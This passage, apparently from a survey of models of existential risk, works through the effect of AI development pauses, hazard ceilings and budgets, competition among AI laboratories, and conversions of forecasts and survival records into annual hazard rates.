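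These judgments determine how productive safety research is in the scenario. Gan represents the capped regime as a 12-month pause at the start, while safety research continues with its usual 5 percent of computing power. For the pause to lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent, each month of that research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year of it multiplies the later hazard by 0.356, reducing the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. All later productivity figures are relative to the fitted rate of 8.3 percent per month.

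### How much knowledge a ceiling requires

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Can the regulator keep both promises?

With no safety knowledge, the final AI has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge must therefore reach at least

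Z = ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05,

or nearly six halvings. Extra computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Moving all of it to safety, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast. At the fitted productivity that is 0.236 a month, so the laboratory needs at least 4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, compared with a minimum of 17.2 months at the fitted productivity of safety research. If research is less productive, the minimum time rises in inverse proportion to productivity. It exceeds 30 months once productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value. A regulator that can't rule out productivity that low can't guarantee both promises under any set of rules.

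Productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore looks for a policy that definitely works. Under this policy, the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half. If the rest goes to safety, knowledge grows 2.59 times as fast as usual during the remaining 18 months.

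At full speed the transition hazard is as large as the state hazard, so the final step requires one more halving, and Z must reach 4.74. At the fitted productivity, the policy raises Z to 6.84, so it works as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value (4.74/6.84). Between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, nobody knows whether any policy can meet both commitments.

If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of those services. Other versions reduce this loss by leaving customers some computing power, but they work only if safety research is more productive.

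| Policy after the initial learning | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Catastrophe probability at fitted productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months' learning, all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months' learning, 40% of computing power to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 months' learning, usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

Gan does not convert risk into lost services, but the utility functions in Jones's stopping problem suggest how large a gain might justify an 8 percent risk. If people would otherwise stay at today's consumption forever, and the danger ends when the climb does, taking the risk raises expected welfare under log utility if consumption eventually rises by more than 70 percent. With γ = 2, consumption would have to roughly double. A 75 percent risk would require consumption to rise more than 65 million-fold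 under log utility, and with γ = 2 no increase would be enough.

The productivity thresholds do not depend much on the scenario's most disputed number, the full-speed probability of catastrophe, as long as the ceiling changes in proportion. When Gan lowers that probability from 75 percent to 25 and the ceiling to 0.0102 a month, the thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69. With the original ceiling, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.35. The thresholds are more sensitive to whether knowledge gained from weak models protects people from strong ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value during the climb, the policy of putting all spare computing power into safety requires a productivity of 1.07, above the fitted value.

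### Ceilings and budgets

A ceiling on the hazard rate gives little protection by itself. A laboratory that stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.476, and its probability of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly worse than the 75 percent at full speed. The policies in the table do far better because their hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the 30 months and reaches it, if at all, only at the end.

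How a laboratory complies with the hazard ceiling therefore matters as much as the ceiling itself. Gan also simulates a laboratory that develops AI at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power to safety research. At the fitted productivity of safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 64.5 percent. If safety research is half as productive, and we rescale the hazards so that developing at full speed throughout still gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, compliance raises that probability to 81.6 percent. The laboratory takes up to 25 months longer to reach a given level of capability and spends much of that time at the highest hazard the rule allows.

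A budget would limit the cumulative hazard instead of the rate. Holding the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent requires a budget of −ln(0.92), or 0.083. A laboratory could use that up in about seven weeks at the ceiling, in two days at the hazard of 1.20 a month that the full-speed path reaches at the end, or over 30 months at an average of 0.0028 a month. The budget would allow all three because they have the same probability of catastrophe, while the ceiling would rule out the second.

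Gan points out that a budget has the same deadline problem, because safety knowledge still takes time to build. A budget would also be harder to enforce than a ceiling, because an assessor has to add up hazard estimates for the whole period instead of estimating only the present hazard, and errors in the same direction accumulate. A laboratory that has used up its budget would have to shut down the AI it already operates, because that AI still has a state hazard even if research is paused.

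The two rules differ most over the long run. If a budget B covers all future time, the probability of long-run survival is at least e^(−B). A permanent ceiling sets no such minimum. At a constant hazard of 0.0492 a month, for example, the probability of surviving ten years is about 0.3 percent.

### When a pause lowers the cumulative hazard

A pause in development gives safety researchers more time, but it also leaves people exposed to the existing AI for longer. Let w be the hazard rate while development stands still, m the amount by which safety knowledge grows each month, and A the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead if nobody pauses. During the pause the hazard falls from w as knowledge grows, so a pause of τ months adds

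w(1 − e^(−mτ))/m

to the cumulative hazard. If development then resumes along the same path, the extra knowledge multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−mτ), which saves A(1 − e^(−mτ)). The pause lowers the total if the saving is larger, and that reduces to

mA > w.

Waiting another month for research is worthwhile only if the hazard still ahead, multiplied by the share of it that the month's research removes, exceeds the hazard of waiting that month. Gan traces this condition to a 2021 post by Damon Binder and to Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

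At the start of the scenario, a one-month pause with safety research at the usual pace lowers total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 and adds only 0.002, because the first AI is not very dangerous and nearly all the hazard lies ahead. The two amounts are equal at month 15.9. After that, such a pause raises total hazard, since the current AI is dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The break-even point is month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, and month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

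The condition shows whether a pause helps, but not when it helps most. A later pause could help more because stronger AI might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to become obsolete. Gan says that Bostrom's paper includes a model with several phases in which a later pause can be worth more. In Gan's own scenario, a 12-month pause should come at the start, even if the productivity of safety research triples during the climb. It should wait until month 9.2 only if productivity triples and half of early knowledge also loses its value. Even then, waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

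A rule that slows development without producing any safety knowledge usually makes catastrophe more likely. For example, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. A complete pause at the start is an exception because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits, so the laboratory later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything.

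That benefit depends on the assumption that transition hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1 in the earlier notation). If ζ is above 1, racing to catch up after a pause adds danger, possibly more than the pause avoided. Critics of pauses call the stockpile of unused computing power an overhang, and Gan notes that Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire.

A regulator may also learn about the dangers as development proceeds. According to Gan, *Technology Speed Limits* (Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how this learning will happen. Gan's regulator, by contrast, knows how dangerous each AI is without protection but not how much protection will come from research, and it has to commit to a rule before finding out.

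### If the danger does not end

All these calculations set the hazard to zero once the period is over, so they don't show what happens if a small hazard remains. Jones's society either stops using AI and is safe for ever, or survives a single gamble and faces no other. Gan stops counting the hazard at the end of the climb, arguing that an AI still under control by then may help to align its successors.

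In Jones's stopping problem, the best period of AI use depends on whether the hazard comes from that use. A permanent hazard μ that exists regardless of AI changes the denominator of W from ρ, the discount rate, to ρ + μ. Like ρ, it has no effect on the best stopping date, although it reduces long-run survival to zero. The result changes if each year of AI use adds 0.01 percentage points to a permanent annual hazard, so that 40 years of use would leave a hazard of 0.4 percent a year. With ρ = 2 percent, the best period of use then falls from 40 years to 7.5 under log utility, and from 4.5 years to 11 months with γ = 2. If ρ is below 1.5 percent, the society should never start using AI.

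The one-off gamble is even more sensitive to a permanent hazard. Suppose adoption leaves a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. With 10 percent growth, no gain in lifespan and γ = 2, the highest acceptable adoption risk falls from 4.9 percent to 0.02 percent. With γ = 3, the society should refuse AI even if adoption itself carries no risk. Near-log utility still gives a cut-off of 30 percent, and halving the death rate still justifies a 24 percent risk with γ = 2. The permanent hazard therefore matters most where the acceptable risk was already lowest, because richer people with γ above 1 gain little from further growth and still face the hazard every year.

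A permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year hardly changes the case for spending to reduce a one-off risk. The baseline in Jones values only the remaining lives of people alive today, about 30 years each after the risk has passed, and the hazard shortens those years by about 1.5 percent on average. The hazard would matter far more to someone who also counted distant generations.

In an appendix, Gan lets the state hazard continue after the climb. Capability stops rising but safety research goes on, so the hazard keeps shrinking by about 8 percent a month. He rescales the hazards so that the total probability of catastrophe at full speed is still 75 percent, and adjusts each rule to use the same 12 months of delay. The table gives the fall in that probability, in percentage points.

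| Rule | No hazard afterwards | A quarter of the hazard comes afterwards | Final state hazard continues in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 58.6 | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Pause with extra safety research | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Ceiling, met by slowing down | 10.5 | 19.8 | 52.3 |
| Using only older AI models for AI research | 6.8 | 12.4 | 29.8 |

Rules that delay development late in the climb look much better when danger continues, because the knowledge they add at the end protects everyone afterwards. The early pause looks hardly any better, but it was already effective.

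The rescaling hides how much hazard the main calculation leaves out. At full speed, the final AI has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month even after 18 months of safety research. If that hazard shrinks by about 8 percent a month instead of dropping to zero, it adds 6.9 to the original cumulative hazard of 1.386, and the probability of catastrophe is above 99.9 percent.

The slower policies also become riskier if state hazard declines gradually. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy with an 8 percent risk reaches the ceiling just as the climb ends, when half of its hazard, about 0.025 a month, is state hazard. If that half declines at the pace of the usual safety research, it adds 0.41 to the cumulative hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe from 8 to about 39 percent. At the fitted productivity, the same policy has built up so much knowledge that the probability rises only from 2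 to about 5 percent.

The hazard in the appendix still fades away, so its total is finite. If a hazard of 0.1 percent a year remains forever, the probability of long-run survival is zero under every policy. Civilisation's expected lifetime is then about 920 years under the policy with an 8 percent risk during the climb, and about 250 years at full speed. Pacing is still very valuable, but it only delays the catastrophe.

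A permanent hazard also changes the condition for a pause. If safety knowledge can reduce that hazard, A is infinite and mA exceeds w for any pause in which people learn something about safety. But the total hazard is still infinite after the pause, so comparing totals no longer helps, and life expectancy is a better guide. A year of safety research at the usual pace would cut a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year to 0.036 percent, raising survivors' life expectancy from 1,000 years to about 2,800.

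## What happens when many actors can each cause the catastrophe?

A safety rule protects civilisation only if it covers everyone who can cause the catastrophe. Today that may be a few governments, but cheaper technology could extend the power to thousands of laboratories or individuals. Suppose E actors each have a probability P of causing the catastrophe in any year, and act independently. (E is a number of actors here, not an average.) All of them must refrain in every year, so the probability of surviving y years is

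S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey) ≈ exp(−EPy).

When P is small, each actor adds a hazard of about P, and the hazards sum to EP.

Sotos (2018) uses this formula to model civilisation's lifespan in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. E depends on the technology and who has access to it, while P covers every reason an actor might use it, from hatred to incompetence. The median survival time is ln 2/(EP), or about 0.7/(EP), and the mean is about 1/(EP).

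| Actors who could end civilisation | E | P per year | Median survival | Years until the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the United States and Russia | 2 | 0.00035 | 990 years | 14 |
| Biologists, after a few more advances | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 693 years | 10 |
| Hospital staff who engineer viruses for patients | 1 million | 1 in a billion | 693 years | 10 |

These are examples, not estimates, since nobody has measured P. For E, Sotos counts people who wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques. About 1.5 million people wrote at least one between 2008 and 2015, and about 180,000 wrote five or more. He treats them as a pool of people with relevant skills, since far fewer actually engineer organisms. If all 180,000 could end civilisation, a median survival time of at least 1,000 years would require each person's annual probability of doing so to be below about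 one in 260 million.

The results also depend on whether a single attack ends civilisation. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper with ten billion people, each with a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Civilisation lasts 8,000 years on average in that model. If every attack were final, the same numbers would give a hazard rate of 1,000 a year and a mean survival time of under nine hours. In Cooper's model, the population can regrow between attacks, and a smaller population contains fewer attackers.

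### When access spreads

If the number of actors grows at a rate r, the hazard rate is E₀Pe^(rt), where E₀ is the number today. The cumulative hazard is then

Λ(t) = E₀P(e^(rt) − 1)/r.

Suppose the median would be 600 years with a constant number of actors, so that E₀P = ln 2/600. Survival reaches one half when Λ(t) = ln 2, which gives

(e^(rt) − 1)/r = 600, or t = ln(1 + 600r)/r.

With r = 1 percent a year, t is (ln 7)/0.01, or 195 years. Sotos gives approximately 190. By then there are seven times as many actors as at the start.

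A one-time reduction in the risk from each actor helps surprisingly little when the number of actors is growing. Cutting P a hundredfold would raise the median from 600 years to 60,000 if E were constant, but only from 195 years to 640 if E grew at 1 percent a year. The number of actors cannot grow exponentially forever, and Sotos uses the growth model only for short periods.

Long-run survival is possible only if the product EP falls fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. If E grows at a rate r and P falls at a rate k, the total hazard is E₀P₀/(k − r) when k is larger than r, and infinite otherwise. In the 600-year example with r = 1 percent, the chance of long-run survival is 89 percent if P falls by 2 percent a year, 31 percent if it falls by 1.1 percent, and zero if it falls by 1 percent. Capping the number of actors is not enough, because P must still fall faster than 1/t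 when E is constant.

Better defences can lower E instead, because an actor counts only if it can build a weapon and deliver it successfully. Sotos doubts that defences would keep E at zero. There may be very many possible attacks, each needing its own defence, and a vaccine helps only after people have tested, manufactured and distributed it. If each new kind of attack leaves civilisation exposed for a year and adds 0.001 to the cumulative hazard, a thousand such attacks add 1. The total is finite only if new attacks eventually stop appearing, or if defenders close each gap so much faster than the last that the added hazards have a finite sum.

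Sotos also claims that allowing P to vary around its mean always lowers survival, but this holds only for differences among actors. If one actor among 10,000 is certain to attack this year and the rest never would, the average P is one in 10,000. Putting that average into the formula gives a 37 percent chance of surviving the year, but the true chance is zero. Uncertainty about a P that all the actors share raises the chance of survival, as uncertainty about any hazard does.

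### When each actor bears only part of the loss

Sotos takes P as given, but companies and governments choose how much risk to run, and their choices depend on who gains and who would lose.

Suppose two companies each choose an amount x of a risky activity this year, between 0 and 1. The activity earns the company x − x²/2, so additional activity earns less as x rises. It also adds x percentage points to the annual hazard. In a catastrophe, each company would lose a future worth 40, in the same units as its earnings.

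Raising x slightly earns a company 1 − x per unit and costs it 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 in expected losses, so it stops at x = 0.6. But the same increase also costs the other company 0.4. A single planner counting both companies' losses would use a cost of 0.8 and stop at x = 0.2.

| | Each company decides alone | A single planner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Activity per company | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Annual hazard | 1.2% | 0.4% |
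| Earnings per company | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Expected loss per company | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Net gain per company | −0.06 | 0.02 |

When the two companies decide separately, both end up worse off than if neither had done anything. But neither wants to stop alone, because it would give up earnings of 0.42 and still face an expected loss of 0.24 from its rival's activity. With a third company, a planner would ban the activity, but each company deciding separately would still choose an activity level of 0.6, and the hazard would rise to 1.8 percent.

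A higher hazard does not by itself rule out long-run survival. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner gives up consumption until C^(1−γ) = βδv. Suppose N identical actors replace the planner, each producing 1/N of the hazard and considering only its own future. The condition becomes

C^(1−γ) = βδv/N.

This is the same as dividing the value of the future by N. Ten actors would therefore behave like the governments in the earlier test that valued the future at a tenth of its worth. In that test, long-run survival fell from 64 percent to about 10 percent. The hazard still declines at the same long-run rate if the number of actors stays constant.

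If the number of actors grows at a rate n, the hazard eventually changes at the rate

[βn − (β − α)(γ − 1)g]/(β + γ − 1).

With the simulation's values, the hazard stops falling once n reaches 0.5 percent a year, and long-run survival becomes impossible. This assumes that new actors only divide up the existing hazard. If they also add hazards of their own, as in Sotos's model, the limit on n is lower.

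### Racing for a prize

Competition gives actors a further reason to take risks if the first to succeed wins a large prize. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, where AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk rises.

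Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from her university (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The two companies in the example above are in a similar position. *Competitively Irresponsible*, a 2025 working paper, likewise argues that developers can be reckless even if they fear being wiped out far more than they value winning. This requires a technology that gives the most reckless developer a strong competitive advantage.

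Limiting resources does not always make the race safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether those resources raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. The UChicago Harris article adds that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then do more safety work as well as move faster.

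The firms in this model choose once, and the race ends when AGI arrives. The model therefore covers a single gamble and includes no later hazard, so it doesn't address whether the hazard would fall fast enough for long-run survival.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing laboratories into the 18-month AI scenario described earlier. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

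The laboratories race partly because one that delays alone is less likely to win the prize. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning by about 5 percent in relative terms, and because the prize makes up half of the value at stake, this reduces its expected value by 2.5 percent. Discounting reduces it by another 0.25 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. The laboratory's own delay would avoid only a third of the hazard that the industry would avoid if all three waited. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.0275, or 0.083. A common rule that delayed all three together would not change anyone's odds of winning, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard by just 0.0025.

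| Who decides | Computing power for capability research | Months to the strongest AI | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories, racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

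The row for three racing laboratories is an input. Gan kept the scenario's 75 percent probability at full speed and chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend 50 percent on research. The other rows follow from that choice. Each laboratory produces an equal share of the hazard, so the higher risk with more laboratories comes entirely from faster racing. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent.

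Safety requirements that don't limit speed have a limited effect in this model. If every laboratory must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories raise the share they spend on research to 75 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

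As before, Gan counts the hazard only until the strongest AI arrives, so the 6 percent under a common rule means at most a 94 percent chance of long-run survival. The laboratories also set their research shares once and cannot react if a rival speeds up, which leaves out one of the main ways competitors might restrain each other.

### When fear of ruin slows everyone down

If a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough, an actor will hold back for its own sake. Each company in the two-company example would stop completely if it valued its future at 100 instead of 40. A commenter on the post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a more extreme game, in which any strike by either side ruins both, so neither gains by striking. The post's author replies that an AI race has this form only if doom is certain, but that mutual restraint becomes a more common result if the loser's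 AI can cause doom too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this kind of restraint over an infinite future. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed s, also between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is zero while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. When that capability is above the threshold, the hazard rate is positive and may grow with its distance above the threshold.

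If both firms start at the threshold and race forever, they move further and further above it, the hazard never falls, and the long-run probability of survival is zero. If they instead advance at speed s, the hazard stays at zero and they are certain to survive. Even firms that start above the threshold can keep the cumulative hazard finite by pausing until safety catches up. This is the only one of the three game models in which the firms' behaviour determines whether the hazard falls enough for long-run survival.

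Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms move at full speed, profits grow at a − b. At the safe speed they grow at s(a − b). When the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and the discount rate is r, the two futures are worth, relative to current profits,

1/(r + λ − (a − b)) for racing, and 1/(r − s(a − b)) for pacing.

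Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard, λ, is at least as large as the extra growth from racing, (1 − s)(a − b).

Suppose a = 10 percent a year, b = 5 percent, r = 8 percent and s = 0.5. The lower limit is then 2.5 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh also find an upper limit of (1 − s)a, which is 5 percent here. They mostly study equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities and safety but not to past behaviour.

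| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do in equilibrium | Long-run survival from a tie at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not | zero if they race |
| 2.5% to 5% a year | Either racing or pacing | zero or certain |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing throughout is not | certain if they pace |

A smaller hazard can therefore be worse for long-run survival. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, racing is worth 25 times current profits and pacing only 18, so the firms race, even though catastrophe then arrives after 100 years on average and would never arrive under pacing. Greater patience doesn't change these limits when the hazard is constant, but it favours pacing if the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold.

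In the middle range, the threat of a future race can restrain the firms. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and both race forever if either starts racing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above the upper limit, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

However, fear of ruin may come too late to stop the race. With a hazard of 6 percent a year and the other numbers unchanged, two tied firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 7.3 years. If catching up takes longer, they lose too much by waiting, so they race until the catastrophe happens.

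Secrecy also weakens restraint, because a firm whose progress stays hidden until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, with a hazard of 3 percent a year, the threat of a race sustains pacing only if the rival notices within about 3.9 years. At 4 percent, the firms can tolerate a delay of 15 years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding evaluators from outside the firms could shorten the delay.

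The other models give mixed support to the idea that one actor's restraint leads others to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues slow down when a competitor credibly promises to do so. In Gan's model, if one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may also wait because they can learn from their rivals' experiments without taking the risk themselves.

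Survival in Fudenberg and Koh's model is certain only if the hazard is also exactly zero below the threshold, because any constant positive hazard there would rule out long-run survival. The model has only two firms, which can observe each other and want to avoid ruin. Thousands of small laboratories could not easily watch one another, and the threat of ruin would not deter someone who wanted to cause it.

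## What evidence is there about the size of the hazard and its long-run path?

Most of the hazard rates so far have been assumptions chosen to show how a model behaves. Researchers who want to estimate the actual hazard can look at how long humanity has survived or ask forecasters what they expect. Both kinds of evidence cover a limited period, but the probability of surviving forever also depends on the hazard at all later times.

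### Natural catastrophes

Natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease are the easiest to bound, because our ancestors faced them too. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, bounded the combined hazard without estimating each danger separately. If the natural hazard is a constant μ, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt), so a long record of survival counts against high values of μ. They set the limit at the value that makes the record a tenth as likely as it would be with almost no hazard. The genus *Homo* emerged about two million years ago, which gives

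μ = ln 10 / 2,000,000 ≈ 0.00000115 a year,

or one in 870,000. This is a ceiling, not an estimate, and it depends on the record and the standard of proof.

| Record of survival | Years | Ceiling if the record must be at least 1/10 as likely | Ceiling if it must be at least a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
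| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The lowest ceiling, one in 870,000 a year, is based on the survival of the whole genus, although several human species died out in that time. It is close to the rates for comparable species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, which implies a rate of about one in 890,000 a year if the hazard is constant. Correcting for gaps in the record raises the median to 970,000 years. The highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about one in 560,000 a year. The ceiling therefore looks like a reasonable order of magnitude but not a firm maximum.

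The ceilings would be too low if only a long-lived species could develop the science to study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long that development takes. In the simplest, where science arises through a single chance event, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two. The record stops being useful evidence only if science needed a nearly fixed time of close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

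The ceilings don't cover dangers that our ancestors never faced. For a rough comparison, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, between one in three and even, and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On these assumptions, the chance of extinction in 1962 was at least 0.033 percent, more than 250 times the lowest ceiling. Averaged over the 80 years since 1945, the crisis adds about 0.0004 percent a year, which is more than three times the lowest ceiling but far below the highest.

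### Turning forecasts into hazards

Most published figures for man-made dangers are judgments. Converting each probability P to a cumulative hazard, Λ = −ln(1 − P), and dividing by the number of years it covers gives an average hazard rate.

The best-known estimate is Toby Ord's, which *High risk, low reward* reports as a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century. This is one author's judgment, and it includes permanent ruin as well as extinction. It implies a cumulative hazard of 0.182, or 0.18 percent a year over 100 years. (If the period ends in 2100, 80 years after Ord published the estimate, the rate is 0.23 percent a year.) *High risk, low reward* also cites a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent. Participants were probably more worried about extinction than most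 people.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more elaborate method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams, the participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and later debated in mixed groups. They could revise their answers at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and for predicting what other participants would say, but not for accuracy on questions about 2100.

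*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median chance of extinction by 2100 as 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. The medians for a "catastrophe" were 20 and 9 percent, but the tournament defined that as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so those figures don't belong in the survival formula. The review article *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed nearly everyone across a very wide range of environments and left the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

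| Forecast | Probability | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard per year | Survival for 1,000 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, this century | 16.7% | 0.182 | 0.18% | 0.16 |
| Oxford conference, 2008 to 2100 | 19% | 0.211 | 0.23% | 0.10 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 to 2100 | 6% | 0.062 | 0.079% | 0.45 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 to 2100 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.013% | 0.88 |

The last column assumes that the average rate continues after the forecast period ends, which is not part of any of these forecasts. If Ord's one in six comes entirely from a single gamble this century, after which the world is safe, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.83 instead of 0.16.

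These forecasts are also several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2022. The AI Futures Project's more recent figure of 75 percent, which Gan uses, implies a hazard rate of 0.92 a year over 18 months, about 500 times Ord's average. But the 75 percent is conditional on companies developing AI at full speed, while Ord's figure is an overall judgment about the century that includes futures in which they don't. Combining the two also requires a probability for the full-speed scenario.

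### A careful conversion

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used forecasts from a forecasting tournament to estimate the annual hazard of extinction from engineered pathogens. The median forecast of the probability of such an extinction by 2100 was 1 percent among biosecurity experts, who numbered only 14, and 0.01 percent among superforecasters. Spreading the experts' figure evenly over the 77 years from 2023 would give a hazard of 0.013 percent a year.

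Clancy first corrected for other events that might come before a pandemic. A forecaster who expects AI to transform or destroy civilisation by 2060 may give a low probability of an engineered pandemic by 2100 for that reason alone, even if they think the danger is high until then. Clancy used the participants' answers about extinction and explosive economic growth to estimate the probability they would give if no such change came first. This raised the experts' probability from 1 percent to 1.43 percent.

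Clancy then assumed that nobody can engineer an extinction-level pathogen until a new capability arrives, in about 2037 on the experts' forecasts. The whole cumulative hazard has to fit into the remaining 63 years, so the rate is

−ln(1 − 0.0143)/63 ≈ 0.00023,

or 0.023 percent a year, about 1.75 times the simple figure. The same steps give 0.00016 percent for superforecasters. The two groups differ by a factor of about 140, even after months of debate, and a better conversion can't settle which is right.

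The tournament also asked about engineered pandemics that kill more than 1 percent of humanity, with separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. After Clancy's correction, the experts' probabilities are 1.26, 9.06 and 14.62 percent. For the years from 2030 to 2050, the average hazard is therefore

ln(0.9874/0.9094)/20 ≈ 0.0041.

| Period | Experts, hazard per year | Superforecasters, hazard per year |
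|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2030 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.41% | 0.06% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.13% | 0.05% |

Both groups' forecasts in the tournament imply a hazard that rises and then falls, consistent with the time of perils hypothesis. Clancy regards this as weak evidence because most of the changes in the hazard are much smaller than the disagreement among participants. Clancy's main model leaves out the later fall and keeps the hazard constant from the arrival of the dangerous capability until some major change ends the present era. Clancy also warns that it may be wrong to extend the forecasts hundreds of years past 2100.

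### Eighty years without a catastrophe

No catastrophe has ended civilisation in the roughly 80 years since people first built nuclear weapons. At a constant hazard δ, the chance of such a record is e^(−80δ), which falls to 5 percent when

δ = ln 20 / 80 ≈ 0.037.

The 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 3.7 percent a year. This rules out very little, since every rate in the table of forecasts is at least 16 times lower. At the upper limit, the probability of surviving a century would be only 2.4 percent.

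The record also helps little in choosing among the forecasts, because it raises the odds of the superforecasters' rate relative to Ord's by a factor of only 1.15. Raising them twentyfold would take about 1,800 years without a catastrophe.

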